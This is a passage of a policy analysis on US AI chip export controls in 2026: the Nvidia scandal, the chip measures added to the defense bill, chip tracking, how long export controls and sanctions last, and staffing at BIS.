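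Republican and Democratic supporters described the scandal differently. KIOS quotes John Moolenaar, a Republican, as saying Nvidia had shown "a pattern of disregard for national security," while Warren called the affair "a huge corruption scandal" and also blamed the Trump administration. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Republicans could vote for the chip measures without accepting the Democrats' accusations, since the bills restrict exports and contain no finding about who was responsible for past ones.

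### A divided administration

Bessent and Lutnick disagreed in public, which cabinet members rarely do. Bessent criticized the delay over Megaspeed, and his department helped write the November rule that BIS released. Two people told Reuters that White House officials had discussed whether to push Lutnick out. Trump then said he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick. Lutnick has agreed to attend a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 17, and the committee has voted to subpoena him if he doesn't.

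However, Bessent supported only some of what the hawks wanted. On November 20 he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place," the Associated Press reports. He wanted Commerce to act against Megaspeed and against remote access, but saw no need for more limits on older chips such as the H200.

White House staff had been helping with the AI OVERWATCH Act for some time. In January, while David Sacks was attacking the bill, Mast said his revision drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November 9 the White House had also revised the bill and commented on the MATCH Act.

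The Korea Times reports that Trump had not spoken in favor of the three bills by November 11. But Eastland notes that he has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips out of China. Trump can therefore accept the strictest part of the package without changing his stated policy. The provisions on remote access and chipmaking tools would limit him more.

### Nvidia's change of position

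Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics." By then, Nvidia's board had set up a committee to oversee export compliance, and the company had said it was no longer shipping H200s to China. On November 30 it had also announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' locations for US government audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

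Nvidia changed its position on enforcement more than its position on sales. When Huang told the Senate that American companies should get the best chips, Jim Banks accused him of reversing himself on the GAIN AI Act. But Huang had expressed the same principle in December 2025, while he was trying to defeat that bill. In the week of the hearings, he was still arguing against a complete ban on sales to China.

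Nvidia had little revenue left to lose from limits on direct sales to China. It had told investors not to expect any revenue from the country, where the government was already holding up most H200 deliveries. Restrictions on Chinese customers' use of foreign data centers threatened much more revenue, and in November The Information reported that Nvidia had been one of their strongest opponents in Washington. Lau and colleagues add that the company was looking for Democratic lobbyists before the hearings, so it was preparing to argue with the new majority as well as apologize to it.

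### What was already under way

The three measures predated the scandal. They were already in the Senate's package in mid-July, more than three months before the first report about Huang and Alice Huang. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also advanced versions of all three, according to a report that Senator Jim Banks's office reproduced.

The scandal also did not make the ban on Blackwell sales noticeably stricter. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month extension of Trump's existing policy. Lau and colleagues report that a November version would have banned the most advanced chips permanently, but by December the reported minimum was again 18 months.

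The scandal probably mattered most at the stage where the GAIN AI Act failed.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the Senate's bill? | Yes | Yes |
| In the House's bill? | No | No |
| White House | Lobbied against it | Helped to revise one bill and commented on another, without endorsing them |
| Nvidia | Openly campaigned against it | Sought changes in September, then faced investigations |
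| Result | Negotiators dropped it | Leaders agreed to include them |

By the time negotiators made their decisions, lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's compliance and the White House's relationship with Huang. Removing the bills would have looked like a favor to Nvidia and the White House. Eastland reports that the bills survived the negotiations with minimal changes.

The scandal's effect is hard to separate from the election's because the first report appeared five days before the vote. Democrats would have demanded the measures anyway, as Chuck Schumer had in September. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but this doesn't show that they cared about chip exports. The scandal better explains Johnson's public support and Nvidia's new tracking requirement, while the election better explains why Republicans had to take Democratic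 demands seriously.

Chinese AI companies also reacted to the scandal. Reuters reported in November that they were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered computing abroad because they feared new limits.

### The block on Blackwell sales

The package would stop chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. People have described the provision as both temporary and permanent, possibly because of the words "at least". If the provision locks the performance thresholds for 18 months, as the earlier House text did, the ban would continue afterwards unless officials loosened it.

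Banks's own summary reads more like a ban that expires. An administration that wanted to sell Blackwells could wait out a temporary ban instead of changing the thresholds, as a permanent one would require. If the 18 months begin when Trump signs the bill in December 2026, they will end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. They would end later if they began only when the administration submitted its AI strategy, as in the House text.

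The Senate's July version doesn't prohibit sales of the H200, although Warren summarized part of the package as "Don't send chips to China." Commerce would have to license each export of such chips individually. It would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, use up foreign factory capacity, break the rules on who may use the chips or help unauthorized people use them remotely.

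Banks said this would put the January 2026 rule on H200 sales into law. Trump's officials could still approve the sales, but they could no longer drop the supply conditions by rewriting a regulation. Economic nationalists would recover part of what they lost when the GAIN AI Act failed.

Congress's power over individual sales is less certain. FDD Action (2026) lists 30 days' notice before a license is granted as a main feature of the April bill, but Banks's July list of key provisions mentions only the certifications. Without a waiting period, members would learn the administration's reasons for a sale but might have no time to object before the chips shipped.

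### Remote access in law

The OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers. Republican Senator Dave McCormick, who had cosponsored the GAIN AI Act, supported these provisions.

The November rule already restricts such rentals, and a statute could settle doubts about BIS's authority to issue it. The statute would also bind a later administration to the restrictions if its final wording requires them, but not if it only authorizes them, as the separate Remote Access Security Act does.

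In mid-November, lawmakers were promoting the Remote Access Security Act as a fourth bill, but leaders agreed on a package of three. Its supporters still got much of what they wanted, because the OVERWATCH Act included some remote-access language.

### Tracking chips under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials can detect and prevent diversion to countries such as China. Its House sponsors include Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster.

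If a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 Nvidia chips and secretly sent 200 to Shanghai, a location check could show that those 200 had moved or had stopped reporting their location. An inventory check could show that only 800 were still in the data center. Neither check would detect remote rentals, so the package needs separate provisions on remote access.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it is requiring some customers to use tracking software, which makes the feasibility objection difficult to maintain. Eastland reports that the company promoted this "new piece of technology" after Huang's hearing.

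The first part of the objection is still reasonable. Software that works for a cooperative cloud company might not work against a smuggler who disconnects the chips or tampers with the reports. A chip that stops reporting could be stolen, broken or in storage, so BIS, which is short of inspectors, would have to follow up. The choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring may make the bill easier to carry out, but a weak inventory rule could amount to asking owners to count their own chips.

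Nvidia's voluntary policy also has a gap that the law could close. Huang blamed smuggling on companies several sales removed from Nvidia, but the Fleet Intelligence requirement applies to Nvidia's foreign neocloud customers. A legal requirement for all advanced chips sent abroad would cover more of the resale chain. It would also bind AMD, and Nvidia could not drop it after the hearings ended.

Tracking may complicate the legal trade with China. Chinese regulators were already suspicious of tracking in 2025, so requiring it on licensed H200s would give them another reason to keep the chips out.

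### The remaining votes

On December 3, congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The third measure, the MATCH Act, keeps its deadline for allies but lets their companies apply to service restricted tools.

That same day, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated an up to 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The estimate looks low now that Scott has approved all three.

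Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. But Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. If he vetoed this one, he would be rejecting a Blackwell ban he says he supports, a month after he helped Nvidia's chief executive get his job back.

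## How long export controls last and why

Supporters of the three chip measures in the defense bill want them in law because BIS can rewrite a rule within days. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* predicts that the bills would create controls that a president "could not trade away over dinner."

Earlier controls only partly support this view. The satellite law lasted about 16 years, but the supercomputer limits kept changing even after Congress legislated on them. The October 2022 chip controls have lasted more than four years without a statute of their own.

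| Measure | Legal form | Main supporters | Main opponents | Time in force | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer thresholds | Rule, plus a 1997 statute on notice | Hawks in Congress | Computer makers, Clinton, Bush | License limits: 5 to 42 months each. Statute: at least 5½ years | Faster computers, and presidents who raised the limits |
| Satellite law | Statute | Hawks in Congress | Satellite makers, Clinton | About 16 years | A new law, which kept the ban on sales to China |
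| October 2022 chip controls | Rule | Biden, security hawks | Chipmakers | Over 4 years so far | Redesigned chips, then the H200 decision |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rule | Biden, security hawks, Anthropic | Nvidia, Microsoft, allied governments | 22 months on the books, never enforced | A new president |
| H20 ban | License requirement set by the administration | Security hawks | Nvidia | About 3 months | Trump's reversal |
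| January 2026 H200 rule | Rule | Trump, Nvidia | Security hawks, economic nationalists | Almost 11 months so far | Chinese import limits, then Nvidia's halt |

Unlike the others, the H200 rule loosened a control, so the usual supporters and opponents of controls swap positions. The supercomputer figures cover the limits announced from January 1996 to January 2001, with each limit's duration counted from its announcement to the next.

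### Rules and statutes

If legal form explains how long export controls last, controls set by statute should outlast those set by agency rules. The satellite law, the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 ban all fit this pattern. Ending the satellite law took a vote of Congress and a president's signature, while the Trump administration could end the H20 ban by itself.

The October 2022 controls don't fit, because they have survived a change of party in the White House and have also grown. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that advanced chips already needed a license for about 40 countries when BIS added five more in November 2026. The controls look less durable when judged by how BIS treats a particular chip. The presumption of denial lasted three years and three months for chips of the H200's class, though it still applies to Blackwell chips.

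The supercomputer case fits only in part, because the 1997 statute let the president set the limits, and a statute protects only what it bars the president from changing.

It is also hard to compare statutes with rules fairly, because Congress passes few statutes on export controls. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, argue that American institutions favor controls run by the executive branch. Congress probably legislates only when a control already has broad support, and that support might have kept the control in place even if it had been a rule.

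### Groups that gain

The H20 ban lasted three months, while the October 2022 controls have lasted over four years, even though much the same groups gained from both: security hawks, American cloud companies that compete with Alibaba, and AI developers with Chinese rivals. A control that benefits several independent groups should have more defenders, but that doesn't explain why the 2022 controls have outlasted the H20 ban.

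The satellite law doesn't fit either, since no large American industry clearly gained from it. The AI Diffusion Rule fits a little better. Anthropic supported it, but Microsoft opposed the caps even though the rule gave large American cloud companies better terms than their smaller competitors. It is hard to say whether Microsoft should count as having gained, and the same problem would come up with most controls.

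*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate how such groups combine. The models played 13 actors, including governments and companies, responding to the October 2022 controls. Each agent received information from public records about the actor it represented and could propose deals to the others.

In one exchange, the agent for the US government first chose to extend the limits to the A800 and H800. The chipmakers' agent offered data on Chinese substitutes and help with lobbying allies in return for legal protection for compliant chips and faster licenses. The government agent gave up its plan and agreed to "calibration". In reality, BIS restricted both chips in October 2023, so the agent's first choice was closer to what happened than the deal was.

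The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which linked the American and Chinese sides. When Le and colleagues told the agents to seek partners across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed it. The researchers acknowledge that this contrast comes from the instructions, so it is weak evidence about which real alliances are possible. They also note that public records capture private negotiation poorly, and the GAIN AI Act failed in private negotiations.

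In a wider test of forecasting who would gain or lose from a policy, agents that exchanged three rounds of messages scored 0.70 out of 1, while a single model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77. The simulation didn't test how long a control lasts once a coalition has won it.

### The president's position

The four chip measures fit this explanation well. Trump abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, reversed his own administration's H20 ban and approved H200 sales to China, but he has kept Blackwell chips out.

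The 1990s laws fit less well. Clinton opposed both, yet the supercomputer law stopped him from ending supercomputer controls, and the satellite law stayed in force throughout Bush's presidency.

Congress can also enact such laws even when the president opposes them. *Forcing the President's Hand* (2020) finds that legislators overcome presidential opposition to sanctions "with surprising frequency" and that presidents often sign and carry out sanctions laws they think unwise.

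Legal form and the president's position therefore explain how long a control lasts better together than separately. A rule lasts as long as presidents want it, while a statute can outlast their support. For rules, though, this explanation is nearly circular, because saying that the H20 ban ended when Trump changed his position is almost the same as saying that it ended. A useful explanation would have to predict the change in his position, for example from Huang's access to him.

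### Thresholds and technical change

Supercomputers are the clearest case of technical change making export controls obsolete. Ordinary computers kept reaching the performance limits, and after 1999 no limit in the table lasted more than a year. The satellite law had no performance threshold that could become outdated. The H20 ban and the AI Diffusion Rule ended too soon for technical progress to matter much.

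As AI chips improve, a fixed limit falls further behind the best ones. An H100 scores 3.3 times the 4,800 limit, and a B300 scores 11 times. The control therefore becomes stricter relative to what American companies can buy, but Nvidia can also argue more easily that the chips China wants are obsolete.

Better software has the opposite effect, because it lets Chinese companies do more with the chips they can get. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, describe how Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a strong open model for its time, on H20s. The company used several techniques to save computing power and memory:

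- It built the model from many specialized parts, a design that gets more out of a fixed amount of computing.
- It used less precise numbers for some calculations, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast.
- It split the model's data across many chips so that each needed less memory.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome hardware thresholds. They rely on Tencent's statement that it used H20s, but Tencent had an obvious reason to name a legal chip. They also studied the training code, but could only narrow the chip down to Nvidia's data-center models from the A100 onward, which include the banned H100. American developers can also use the same techniques on better hardware, so efficient software doesn't necessarily close the gap between them and Chinese developers.

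Technical change explains well why officials revise thresholds, but it doesn't reliably predict whether they will loosen or tighten them. Clinton and Bush raised the supercomputer limits as machines improved, but the Biden administration tightened the 2022 chip limits after Nvidia designed chips to fit under them.

### Expected lifespan

Suppose that a control faces the same chance of reversal, p, every year. It lasts 1/p years on average. To see why, call the average life L. The control uses up one year, and then with probability 1 − p it survives and has the same prospects again:

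L = 1 + (1 − p)L, so L = 1/p

The table compares an executive rule with a 25% yearly chance of reversal and a statute with a 5% chance. Both values are invented for illustration.

| | Executive rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of reversal | 25% | 5% |
| Average life | 4 years | 20 years |
| Chance of lasting at least 4 years | 32% | 81% |
| Chance of lasting at least 10 years | 6% | 60% |

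A few long-lived controls raise the average duration. If each rule had a 25% chance of being reversed each year, more than half would be reversed within three years.

There are too few real cases to give better values. The two 1990s statutes provide about 21 years of experience between them, and in that time one, the satellite law, ended. Dividing one by 21 gives a yearly chance of ending of about 5%. But with only one ending, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 26% a year, or an average life of anywhere from 4 years to over 800.

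The estimated average life of the four chip measures depends on what counts as a reversal. The measures have been in force for a combined total of about 5.6 years, counting the AI Diffusion Rule only until BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Two reversals in that time imply an average life of 2.8 years, and counting the H200 decision as a third lowers the average to about 1.9 years.

The comparison also covers only disputed measures, so it leaves out undisputed controls that may have lasted for decades. All the reversals of chip controls came from one administration, so they are not independent of one another.

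The chance of reversal is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it is 10% in an ordinary year and 50% in a new president's first year. A rule issued three years before a change of president would have a 73% chance of surviving until then (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 36% chance of also surviving the new president's first year. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before a new president took office, so under these assumptions it would have had about a 50% chance of surviving that president's first year.

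### Do sanctions written into law last longer?

Economic sanctions offer many more cases. *A story of institutional misfit* (Hatipoğlu, 2014) compared American sanctions imposed by law with those imposed by executive order and found that the legislated ones last longer. The proposed reason is that a law has more veto points (people or institutions that can each block a change). A president alone can revoke an executive order, but repealing a law requires both chambers of Congress and usually the president.

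Hatipoğlu's statistical method allows a sanction's chance of ending to change over time, so it doesn't need the constant p assumed above. The result could still partly reflect which disputes Congress chooses. If Congress legislates mainly against long-term adversaries, those sanctions might last longer whatever their legal form.

Sanctions set by presidents can last a long time too. Many are based on national emergencies declared under a 1977 law. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* reports that such emergencies often last nearly a decade, and that 39 of the 69 declared by January 2024 were still in force. One likely reason is that many of these sanctions cost American companies little, so few people lobby to end them. Nvidia, by contrast, had much more to gain from ending the H20 ban.

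The Jackson-Vanik amendment is an example of a law that outlived its purpose. From January 1975 it denied normal trade status, which brings lower tariffs, to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive it a year at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013), Russia received normal trade status under a waiver in June 1992, and from September 1994 it held that status as a country in full compliance with the amendment.

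Hardly anyone in Congress objected, but Russia remained subject to the amendment until December 2012. The law had applied to Moscow for almost 38 years but had kept tariffs high for only about 17 of them. Russian leaders resented it, especially after Congress released Ukraine in 2006.

Congress acted when the delay began to threaten American trade. Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2012, and WTO members must give one another normal trade status unconditionally. The United States might not have benefited from many of the promises Russia had made to join until it gave Russia that status. The bill granting it passed the House by 365 votes to 43 and the Senate by 92 to 4. The bill also imposed sanctions on people linked to the imprisonment and death of the Russian lawyer Sergei Magnitsky, so Russia's critics got something in return, as the hawks did in the satellite reform.

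### Controls that survive on paper

As Jackson-Vanik shows, a waiver can remove most of a law's practical effect without repealing it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* notes that sanctions laws typically leave the president substantial discretion. However, *How Congress Can Shape America's Use of Economic Sanctions* (Tama, 2025) observes that the executive branch still imposes the sanctions under most laws that include a waiver. The need to issue a waiver makes officials decide whether to impose the sanctions and gives supporters of the sanctions a chance to object.

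Some laws require the president to certify that a country has met certain conditions. A president can certify this even when the country plainly hasn't met them, but critics can then attack the certification. Congress can also make a law expire unless it votes to renew it. The 2019 sanctions on Syria, for example, needed renewal every five years.

Tama favors flexible laws because a country that can't escape sanctions has little reason to change its behavior. That argument applies less to chip controls, because their supporters mostly want to limit what China can build, whatever its government promises.

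Officials can also weaken a control in how they run it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If Congress requires certifications for such sales, BIS might rush to prepare those too.

Relaxations can exist mainly on paper too, as the H200 licenses did while Beijing held up most of the imports.

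### Staff and money at BIS

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 additional enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Congress decides how much of the request to fund.

The article puts the enforcement share of the request at about $255 million. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Kessler gave a higher figure in July, telling a House committee that enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million. The two figures probably cover different offices, but either would more than double current spending. Kessler also said investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

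The shortage is easiest to see abroad, where BIS had only 25 export control officers when it made the request and wants more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. In fiscal 2025 the bureau carried out 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries. Officers abroad did about 88% of them, or roughly 65 checks each, covering all controlled goods and not only chips. Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS decided on a license, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*; the rest verified goods that had already shipped.

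Enforcement looks stronger when measured by civil and criminal penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But one case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. Large settlements may well frighten other big American companies, but they are weak evidence of how often BIS catches small resellers in countries such as Malaysia.

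A shortage of staff can also make controls stricter, because exporters wait longer for licenses. The budget request includes nothing to reduce the backlog of applications. If Congress pays for the new agents but not for more licensing staff, BIS could become better at catching smugglers while legal sales stay slow.

Slow investigations can also run out of time. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. In February 2026, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, asked Congress to extend this to ten.
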